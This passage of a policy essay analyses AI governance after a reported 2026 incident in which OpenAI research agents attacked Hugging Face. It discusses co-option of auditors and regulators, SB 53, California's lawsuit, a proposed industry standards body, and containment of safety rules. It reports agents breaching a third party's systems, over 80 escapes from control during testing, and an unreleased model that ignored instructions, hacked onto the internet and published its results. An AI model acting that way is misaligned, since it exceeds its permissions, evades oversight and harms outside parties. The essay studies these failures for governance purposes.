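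Nathan Calvin of Encode told Nolan in July that the internal model very much appeared to meet the definition. He asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have the required safeguards before continuing. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that if the attack did not cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project agreed that a plain reading pointed to Critical, though he had doubts about the phrase on severity.

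The critics' case is stronger on the second route, which doesn't mention severity. The agents had the general goal of solving the tasks in a test, and no human directed the attack. OpenAI could still argue that Hugging Face was not well protected in the sense it intended, or that the agents combined familiar techniques and invented no new strategy. It could also argue that the definition describes what a model can do, while this attack involved some 700 agents that shared their discoveries. That last argument would be awkward for the company, since anyone who can run one copy of a model can usually run many.

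In August OpenAI stated that it had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical. This answers the critics about Sol, which played a secondary part in the attack. It is less clear whether the assessment covered the internal research model that drove the intrusion. OpenAI never intended to release that model, so it did not have to prepare a launch or write a system card. A company can most easily leave a model unrated when only its own staff use it, but a threshold that applies during development is meant to cover such models.

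Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, argues that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had already indicated that frontier models could carry out an attack of this kind. That makes it hard for OpenAI to claim that the models' skill surprised it. The signals from May and June are more relevant to the separate question of whether OpenAI should have foreseen that the models would use that skill on a third party's systems.

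### California's suit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. According to Reuters, it was the first suit by a state over the attacks. Fifteen other states had already written to the company. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* lists their demands that the company preserve its records, protect employees who report misconduct, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe.

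California makes two claims. The first is under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models, and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs any social value of unsafe testing.

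International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation, along with court orders and the profits from the alleged misconduct. The state also says in its complaint that OpenAI reported to Bonta's office more than 80 occasions on which agents escaped its control during testing. The count is OpenAI's own, and nobody has confirmed that these were 80 separate cyberattacks. The incidents suggest that the July attack was part of a wider problem, but OpenAI could report them only because it had looked for them.

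The state's allegations about what OpenAI knew vary in strength. Bonta accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", the Los Angeles Times reports. But CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes the complaint as alleging that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. If staff ignored the signs, this may have been strategic ignorance or worse, whereas limited attention or structural secrecy would explain missing them.

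The state may not have to prove what OpenAI's staff knew. California courts have held that a business can violate the Unfair Competition Law without intending to deceive anyone, if its statements were likely to mislead the public. If OpenAI assured people that it tested its models under constant oversight, as the state alleges, and the oversight had serious gaps, its ignorance of those gaps would be a weak defence. What staff knew would still matter for the charge that the company acted knowingly, and could affect the size of any penalty.

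OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that since the incident the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned behaviour by its models. According to the Associated Press, he pointed to the company's technical report, the independent report, stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying when agents depart from instructions. Most of these measures came after the attack, so they address the state's demand for change more than its allegations about May and June. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

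## Co-option: drawing the overseer or the rule to the company's side

The sociologist Philip Selznick gave the term "co-option" its technical meaning in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). He defined it as absorbing new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to its stability or existence. In return, the newcomers gain a say in what the organisation does.

Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that Congress created in 1933 to control floods, sell electricity and develop a poor farming region in the American South. It had powerful enemies, including private electricity companies, and many local leaders distrusted it as an intrusion from Washington. The TVA promised to work through local institutions and handed much of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges. These colleges had close ties to the Farm Bureau, which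 lobbied for better-off farmers. The colleges and their allies then defended the TVA politically.

In return, the colleges changed the TVA. Its agricultural staff began to promote the colleges' interests inside the agency. The TVA gave up a policy of keeping wide strips of land around its reservoirs in public ownership, sided with the colleges in disputes with other federal agencies that worked with poorer farmers, and largely left the Black colleges out of the programme.

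Selznick also distinguished formal from informal co-option. In formal co-option, an organisation gives outsiders seats and titles but keeps control. In informal co-option, it gives real influence to a group strong enough to hurt it, often without announcing it. An AI developer that invites a critic onto an advisory board could be doing either. The TVA was a public body that brought in private interests, so Selznick's account applies equally to a regulator that asks companies to help write its rules.

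### Bribery, lobbying and capture

A company co-opts an overseer by making the overseer depend on it or come to see the problem as it does. This is usually legal, unlike bribery, in which the company buys a decision. It also differs from lobbying, in which the company argues from outside and the official remains free to refuse.

Co-option can produce regulatory capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define capture as an industry deliberately, and consistently or repeatedly, turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. This test is demanding because anyone alleging capture has to show what the public interest required, that the rule departed from it, and that the industry caused the departure. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors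 out, so a company's support for a rule doesn't show that the rule is in the public interest.

### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

Overseers are easiest to win over when the company pays them. The Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in an experiment there, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013).

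The researchers worked with the state regulator on 473 plants and randomly assigned about half to a new system. The researchers, not the plant, then chose the auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. A second team repeated the measurements at some plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported many plants as just below the legal limit when their true emissions were above it. They reported that about 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the researchers' measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much plants differ from one another), and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

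A simple calculation shows why the changes might work. An auditor who cares only about money passes a dirty plant if

V > qP

An auditor weighs the future business that an honest report would lose against the expected loss from a false one, which is the chance of detection multiplied by what the auditor loses if caught. If an honest report would cost the auditor $1,000 in future business and detection would cost $10,000, the auditor lies unless the chance of detection is at least 10%. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally reduces the business they would lose by being honest almost to zero, and repeat measurements raise the chance of detection.

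Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. That makes it hard to blame the false reports on incompetence or on a few dishonest people. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The experiment also had two advantages that AI evaluation lacks. Engineers agree on how to measure smoke, and Gujarat had enough auditors to assign them at random.

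### Boeing and delegated inspection

Regulators sometimes let a company's own employees do the inspecting. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises engineers at aircraft manufacturers to approve parts of a design on its behalf. These engineers owe a duty to the agency, but the manufacturer pays them and makes decisions about their careers.

Boeing's 737 MAX was certified under this system. Its new software, MCAS, could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings activated it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. According to the September 2020 final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

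The committee found that Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of a 2012 simulator test result but did not tell the agency. In the test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated unexpectedly, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. In 2013 other employees planned to present MCAS to regulators as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new could mean more certification work and more pilot training. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who answered said they had perceived potential "undue pressure".

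In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, though a jury later acquitted the one pilot who stood trial. Deception of that kind is not co-option, because it could also mislead an independent inspector. The authorised employees' silence is better evidence of co-option, because they were supposed to monitor the company for the FAA and had reason to fear for their jobs if they did.

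Delegation also has defenders. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the system was effective. American commercial aviation had become very safe while the FAA was using it. The agency's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. After the crashes, Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA a say in which people do the work and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them.

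California delegates more than the FAA did. Under SB 53, the developer's employees test the model, interpret the results and decide whether the company may release it. The law protects them if they report a danger, but they don't act for the state, and no agency approves their appointment.

### How courts came to accept the compliance office

A company can also influence what a law means after it passes, as Lauren Edelman showed with American civil-rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not define it or tell employers how to prevent it. Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), a study of 346 employers, found that they responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. These measures showed attention to the law while leaving managers much of their freedom.

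Personnel managers then told one another that such procedures would protect employers in court. Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger found in *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999) that the profession was promoting this idea before judges had clearly accepted it. Judges later accepted it, and in 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers a defence against some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the available complaint procedure.

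In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and four colleagues measured the change by coding 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether the judge mentioned such a structure, treated it as relevant, and deferred to it. A judge deferred by inferring from the structure's existence that the employer had not discriminated, without asking whether the structure worked. All three became more common over time. Deference was most likely when the employee had little power, and when the legal theory required the judge to assess, without direct evidence, how the organisation worked.

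The study doesn't show that the procedures were useless, and a judge who relies on a complaint procedure that works has made no mistake. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, used records from 708 workplaces to compare employers' programmes. Diversity training did little to bring women and Black employees into management, but making a particular person or committee responsible for the result did more. The cause of the judges' deference is also uncertain. Schneiberg and Clemens warn in *The Typical Tools for the Job* that studies in this tradition often show that an organisation's surroundings affect its behaviour without showing that shared beliefs are the reason. Some judges may have been following the Supreme Court.

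AI laws give developers similar freedom. SB 53 requires a framework but sets no threshold for it to meet, so a judge with no technical training might treat a long framework and system card as proof of care. No court has yet ruled on such a case. Edelman's evidence suggests that one bad ruling is less of a danger than lawyers, consultants and companies settling on a standard package before any judge has asked whether it reduces risk.

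### Who wrote the Code of Practice

European lawmakers deliberately gave companies a role in drafting the AI Act's codes of practice. Article 56 lets the AI Office invite providers of general-purpose models to help draw them up, and says that civil society groups, academics and others may "support the process". Nearly 1,000 participants contributed between September 2024 and July 2025. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the working groups and wrote the drafts.

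Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, alleged in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that the process favoured the developers. The developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and large meetings with little room for discussion. The groups also objected that one of the consultancies helping the Commission run the process did business with Microsoft. A defender of the process could answer that the developers would have to follow the Code, and that only they could tell the chairs which tests were feasible.

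The Code's text is better evidence of company influence than the number of meetings. The third draft, from March 2025, moved large-scale discrimination from the risks every signatory had to assess to a list they could consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested, but discrimination is not among the four risks that the final Code requires all signatories to assess. This suited companies that wanted a shorter list, but it also has a reasonable justification, since the Act reserves these duties for large-scale harms from the most capable models.

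Companies lost on other points. The final Code requires outside evaluators for the most advanced models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code went beyond the Act. If the developers had captured the drafting, they would probably all have been content with the result. The evidence fits limited, informal co-option, in which the Commission gave the companies more influence than other participants in return for the knowledge and signatures it needed.

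The second exception also gives developers less reason to help outside evaluators gain experience, because a developer can more easily say that none is qualified if they are inexperienced.

### Evaluators who need permission

Outside evaluators of AI models depend on developers even when they charge nothing, because developers control access to the models. METR, one of the two organisations that examined the Hugging Face attack, accepts no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. For such an evaluator, V in the formula above is the loss of future access rather than fees. That loss could be large for an organisation whose purpose is to study frontier models.

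The developer may also control publication. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of its report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR added that no other report on its website had required such approval. METR deserves credit for the disclosure, and companies have a legitimate interest in keeping secrets out of public documents. But readers can't know what a company would have refused to approve, and the evaluator writes knowing that the company can block the report.

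OpenAI controlled the scope of the Hugging Face inquiry. It asked METR and Redwood Research to study one week, and the earlier warnings fell outside that week. An evaluator with a limited scope can report honestly on everything it sees and still give the public an incomplete account.

Government evaluators may need a developer's cooperation even though they don't need its money. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, cite a report that Britain's AI Security Institute, for security and intellectual property reasons, often does not publish its results or say whether companies acted on them. They add that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft help pay for academic research on safety testing through a joint fund, and compare this to banks paying the credit rating agencies that rated their bonds. The comparison describes the incentive fairly, but it doesn't show that researchers have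 softened their findings. Showing that would take something like Gujarat's repeat measurements.

### Embedded evaluators and hired auditors

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a closer form of oversight in September 2026. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that the industry should slow down so that safety work could keep up. In an announcement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), he committed Anthropic to giving third-party evaluators "permanent, employee-level access". InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that by the end of November Anthropic was working with evaluators who had access inside the company.

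Employee-level access addresses the problem of scope. An evaluator who can read internal messages and watch a training run doesn't have to rely on the company to choose the right week to examine. At OpenAI, such an evaluator might have connected the message board that one team saw in May with the alert in June. Permanent access should also lower V somewhat, since the evaluator no longer has to earn an invitation to test the next model.

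But someone who works in a company's offices every day, with the same access as its staff, is also in a position like that of Boeing's authorised engineers. How far they resemble those engineers depends on who pays them, who decides what is published and who can dismiss them, none of which is settled by a promise of access. A developer that pays the evaluator, approves the report and can end the contract has every means of influence that the Gujarat experiment took away from the plants. An evaluator with the same access would be much harder to win over if they were paid from a common fund, could write to a regulator without permission and could be dismissed only with a regulator's consent.

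Under the most recent federal arrangement, companies pay their own auditors, as in the old Gujarat model. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that they had pledged to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the statement but gives no terms for what an auditor may publish or when a company may replace one. The companies also promised a roadmap for technical controls to stop models from entering other systems in unexpected ways, so an auditor hired in December would start before the controls it is meant to check are in place.

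Company-paid audits can still work. Companies pay their financial auditors, but those auditors face a public regulator, professional liability and detailed accounting standards. AI auditors so far face little of this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a graded comparison by a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits, but notes that developers' frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

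### An industry body without a regulator above it

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed setting the standards for such audits themselves. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks began before Amodei's essay. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

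According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), SAFA would support outside testing before release, set the criteria for which models need evaluation, write norms for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group was still debating whether SAFA should test models itself.

The companies modelled SAFA on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. The comparison is weakest on enforcement. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers. Most brokers that deal with the public must by law belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. Without the agency, such a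 body is a trade association with a code, like the chemical industry's in its early years.

As far as the reporting shows, the three companies did not set out to avoid a public overseer. In July Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, had proposed an industry-funded body under federal oversight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says his plan would start with voluntary reviews that could become conditions for entering the market. 李 reports that a draft White House order for a joint public and private body stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg's position is that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products.

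SAFA's scope could still favour its founders. According to 李, the first evaluations would probably not cover Meta or many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, but SAFA's standards could bind them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that this would raise a barrier to competitors who had no part in writing the standards. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but asks more broadly whether the industry should police itself, and points out that the company proposing to set the pace is currently in the lead.

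The founders have yet to announce the decisions that will determine whether the plan amounts to co-option. If they pay for SAFA, and SAFA both accredits the auditors and can withdraw accreditation from any who embarrass the founders, the Gujarat problem will recur one level up, in the accreditation of auditors. Giving auditors a right to appeal to a public agency would remove much of that concern.

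### Laws that would make audits count

Some proposals would give private audits legal weight. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in California in 2025. The original bill would have let the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or damage that its model caused. The certificate would have counted in court as evidence of care, so the bill would have written the result that Edelman described into law.

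The effect of such a shield depends on how certifiers compete. Suppose a certificate saves a developer an expected $50 million in lawsuits, and the developer can choose between a strict certifier that passes half of its models and a lenient one that passes 90%. Choosing the lenient certifier is worth an expected $20 million more per model, before fees. State licensing limits this advantage only if the state revokes the licences of lenient certifiers, and it needs someone to repeat their tests to identify them.

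OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would place outside evaluators inside frontier developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). At the end of November, it was still undecided who would license and pay the auditors. Miranda Bogen, who directs AI governance work at the Center for Democracy & Technology and once worked on responsible AI at Meta, argues that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour without other tools. In September, she and her co-authors warned of capture and "regulatory moats". They also noted that industry proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks, which may leave out harms to civil rights, as happened with discrimination in the European Code.

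Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) set out principles for a federal law that would require embedded evaluators, as well as safety tests by government agencies or licensed third parties. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the government could block models it judged unsafe. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large developers can absorb its fixed costs but companies making many small custom models can't, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

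Sacks is right that fixed costs favour large companies, but the same is true of nearly every safety rule, from crash tests to drug trials. Two details of Amodei's plan also count against the charge of capture. InfoCom reports that he wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies would remain liable for harm even if they had followed the rules. A company trying to capture a federal law would be more likely to ask for a single weak national rule and a shield against lawsuits. But Congress could drop those two provisions and keep the evaluators, and the companies might then support a law that served them better than the one Amodei outlined.

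### Do safety tools steer regulators towards voluntary standards?

Yew and Judge argue more generally that safety tools, including evaluations, can direct regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between mechanisms of avoidance, which take conduct outside an existing law, and mechanisms of change, which influence the law itself. Wu's mechanisms of change were mainly lobbying, but Yew and Judge argue that technical work can also influence the law.

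According to Yew and Judge, developers make two claims about evaluations that support each other. They say their tests are rigorous enough to show when a model becomes dangerous, so the public can trust a company that promises to act on the results. They also say the science of testing is "nascent", so legislators should wait. Yew and Judge quote Amodei's 2024 letter on an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in which he wrote that this immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that it should help such testing to mature. Industry-funded research then makes the tests look more rigorous, while there is always more research to do.

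An evaluation tool can be good enough to reveal a problem but too crude to justify an exact legal threshold. Yew and Judge don't claim that the tools are ineffective or that companies built them in bad faith. They rely on companies' statements and the texts of laws, and don't measure whether any legislator chose a weaker rule because of an evaluation.

Their best example of a successful request is the AI Act's exemption for open-source models. In 2021 Google asked for the Act to exclude open-source software because of its importance to innovation, and the final Act contains an exemption, though not for high-risk systems. This is consistent with Google having influenced the Act, but many researchers and small developers also wanted the exemption, so the sequence of events doesn't show who persuaded the lawmakers.

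California and the European Union embraced evaluations, a practice that developers had invented, and attached penalties to them. This counts against the claim that evaluations diverted legislators from binding rules. In Washington the arrangement is still voluntary, but 李 attributes the failure of a stronger plan to two companies that openly opposed new rules. The claim also fits poorly with the calls for binding law from Amodei and other leaders, although they risk little by asking while Congress is unlikely to pass such a law.

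It is easier to defend the narrower claim that developers' safety work has strongly influenced the content of the binding rules. SB 53 calls for thresholds, safeguards and outside assessments because companies had already published frameworks with those headings, and legislators who start from a company's document may never consider a rule that no company has tried. The influence could still be benign, since the companies had worked on the problem for longer than anyone else. To show that it did harm, a critic would have to name a better rule that lawmakers passed over because of it.

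### What expertise justifies

The strongest reason to let companies take part is that they know things nobody else does. They have the models, the computing power and most of the people who have trained a frontier system. ETV Bharat reports concern within the industry that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation lacks the expertise and money to examine increasingly complex models. Industry insiders stand to gain from that opinion, but the FAA's estimate of the cost of taking back all the work it delegates across the aviation industry suggests that the problem is real. An agency that wrote rules without the companies could easily require useless tests or miss dangers that only company staff have seen.

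This argument supports asking companies for information and using their engineers' skills, but not letting them choose who checks their compliance. In Gujarat, the plants still let in the same auditors to take measurements, but no longer chose or paid them. At Boeing, the authorised engineers had the expertise the FAA needed, but the agency still didn't learn about the ten-second result.

Separating the two is harder in AI because so few people are qualified. 李's list of possible scientific advisers to SAFA includes Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the federal testing centre. Some people on the list had not yet been approached, and nothing suggests that either Barnes or Christiano would act improperly. But if the same few experts test the models, advise the government and help to run the industry's own body, assigning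 evaluators at random would do little to make them independent, and it might be hard to find a second team able to repeat the first team's work. Publicly funding evaluator training would therefore do as much for evaluators' independence as a rule about who signs their contracts.

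## Containment: limiting how far a rule reaches inside the company

Even a fully independent evaluator can check only the models and decisions that a rule covers, and the company often has a say in how many that is. A company that practises containment accepts a rule but keeps it where it changes little. (Engineers also use the word for keeping an AI system inside an isolated computing environment, which is a separate subject.)

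Under containment, unlike decoupling, people do follow the rule, but only within a boundary the company has drawn. For example, a developer might promise to test every model it sells and keep that promise, but let its own engineers work with untested models.

Containment can look better than patchy compliance while protecting people less. Suppose half of the danger from a developer's models comes from products on sale and half from internal use, and that the required tests catch everything. Testing 70% of the models in each group would address 70% of the danger, while testing every product and no internal models would address only 50%. But an auditor who checked only the products would find 70% compliance in the first case and full compliance in the second.

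Companies can limit a rule's reach in several ways. Managers can assign the rule to a unit with no authority over launches, which tests the model and writes its report while the product team releases the model on the planned date. Lawyers can write a scope clause that leaves out some models or uses. Even without a written limit, engineers outside the safety team may regard the rule as that team's job and neither look for problems nor report the ones they see.

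### Surgical trainees and the 80-hour week

American hospitals provide an unusually detailed example of a binding rule that reached only part of an organisation. Trainee surgeons traditionally worked 100 to 120 hours a week. From July 2003, the body that accredits medical training limited them to 80 to protect patients and trainees. A hospital that ignored the limit could lose its accreditation. In *Operating Room*, Kellogg (2009) followed two similar teaching hospitals, which she gave the pseudonyms Advent and Bayshore, for 15 months as they prepared for the change.

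The directors of surgery at both hospitals supported the limit and added three trainees to work overnight. First-year trainees, called interns, had been working from 4 a.m. to 9 p.m. They were now supposed to hand unfinished routine work to the night team and go home by 7 p.m. Senior trainees' hours soon fell from about 100 a week to 80, but interns' hours fell only from 120 to 100 because the handovers weren't happening. The hospitals had adopted and funded the limit but had not applied it to interns, who worked the longest hours.

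A handover required a junior to ask a senior to do low-status work, which broke the etiquette of surgery. Senior trainees rewarded interns by giving them interesting operations if they stayed late, and they gossiped about those who tried to leave. Some staff surgeons told Kellogg that they spent less time teaching interns who attempted handovers. The resisters also argued that patients are safer when one doctor follows them from admission to discharge. After about five months, the directors repeated that the night team must accept the work. Some night staff then accepted it but "forgot" to do it. When an operation fell through because a patient's tests were missing, a senior trainee blamed the intern.

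The directors knew less about this than they could have. They had not asked trainees to fill in time sheets, because the accrediting body could have demanded to see them. They wanted the new system working before they recorded it in a form the regulator could follow. Meanwhile, they relied on what the most senior trainees told them, and some of those trainees opposed the change.

By the end of the study, interns were working about 80 hours a week at Advent and still about 100 at Bayshore. The hospitals had similar numbers of supporters (12 reform-minded senior trainees and 20 interns at Advent, 11 and 23 at Bayshore), and at both, supporters complained to one another in canteens and on-call rooms. Kellogg attributes the difference to Advent's relational spaces, her term for places where supporters of every rank involved in a handover could meet out of sight of its opponents. There they could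 agree on who would do what and come to trust that the others would back them. Advent also began to fill one of the night posts with an intern, so a day intern could hand work to an equal.

Meeting in this way was not always enough. *Making the Cut* (Kellogg, 2012) compared Advent with a third hospital, Calhoun, where reform failed despite slightly more organised reformers. Opponents there associated handovers with lower-status colleagues, and higher-status reformers abandoned the cause to protect their standing. Defenders of long hours also described the reforms as "feminine", according to MIT News.

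Three hospitals are too few to establish a general law, and Kellogg cautions that the hours come from interviews and are somewhat idealised. But Bayshore was not an outlier. She cites a national study that found interns' hours met the limit in only a third of general surgery programmes in the first year. Similarly, at AI developers, support from the top and a budget may not be enough to get a safety rule past the middle managers whose work it disrupts. An engineer who delays a launch to report a doubtful test result needs a research lead who won't hold the delay against them.

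### Ethics staff in technology companies

Sanna Ali and colleagues found something similar in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), based on interviews with technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Their companies rewarded measurable results, and ethical problems are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also cut them off from the colleagues and knowledge they depended on. Raising a problem was therefore personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups.

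Ali and colleagues call this decoupling, but part of it is containment. The companies hired people who did work on ethics, but that work had little effect outside their own teams.

A much larger body of research is more encouraging. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. It found that awareness had grown, the work had become more professional and routine, and companies were adopting more toolkits, guidelines and policies. It also found that practitioners still often lacked training, expertise and support from their organisations.

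The two accounts are compatible because a company can adopt a toolkit without giving anyone the power to act on what it reveals. The review's "uneven organizational support" also resembles what Ali and colleagues heard. People who work on ethics are more likely than most to notice obstacles to it, so interviews with them may make companies look worse than they are. The review may be biased in the other direction, since five of its nine authors work at Microsoft. About two thirds of the studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the literature provides better evidence of what practitioners experience than of which arrangements work.

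Most of this research also predates SB 53 and concerns fairness, privacy and transparency in many kinds of companies. It shows that technology companies commonly confine such work to a specialist team, but it doesn't show that a frontier developer under a binding rule would do the same.

### What became of the 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had become a lower priority than products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team told Fortune that its share never came close to 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests.

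Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed with Leike that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI also said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its research. It has not published figures on how much computing power the team received.

OpenAI's promise was narrower than it sounded because it was based on the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. The promised amount would have become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI had held 100 units of computing power then and 1,000 two years later, keeping the promise in full would have taken 20 units, or 2% of the new total. The promise was voluntary, but it is still informative about containment because a company that wanted to limit safety research could do so through its budget without changing its written policy.

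Other developers' reorganisations are equally hard to interpret. In March 2023 Microsoft closed its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's principles, but kept its central Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules. Microsoft said that over six years it had increased the number of people accountable for those principles across its product teams and the central office. That would mean the work had spread through the company, unless the remaining staff mostly wrote policy, in which case designers had less help applying the principles when they made decisions.

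The same ambiguity surrounds OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, different people now lead the work on different risks.

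Earlier that month OpenAI had moved its whole safety department under Mia Glaese, its vice-president for research and safety. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, thought the move essential to giving safety engineers an earlier say in model development and launches. An earlier say would be the opposite of containment, but a safety lead who reports to the head of research may find it harder to oppose a research decision.

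Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, argues that regulation can make the problem worse because companies respond to each new demand by adding committees and compliance roles, which scatters the authority to intervene. He offers this as a hypothesis without data, and is writing mainly about banks, hospitals and others that buy their AI from suppliers. A frontier developer controls its models directly, but his warning about advisory committees without a veto still applies to it.

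### Models that only employees use

Developers use their most capable models internally before release, and sometimes never release them. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed within a week in July 2026. One was the Hugging Face attack. In the other, an unreleased model ignored instructions to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Neither incident involved a version that customers could use, so a rule that applied only from public release would not have covered them.

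OpenAI's legal document under SB 53, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, applies the company's risk process to models released externally, and "in some cases internally with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". SB 53 covers catastrophic risk from internal use more broadly, and mentions models that circumvent oversight only as an example.

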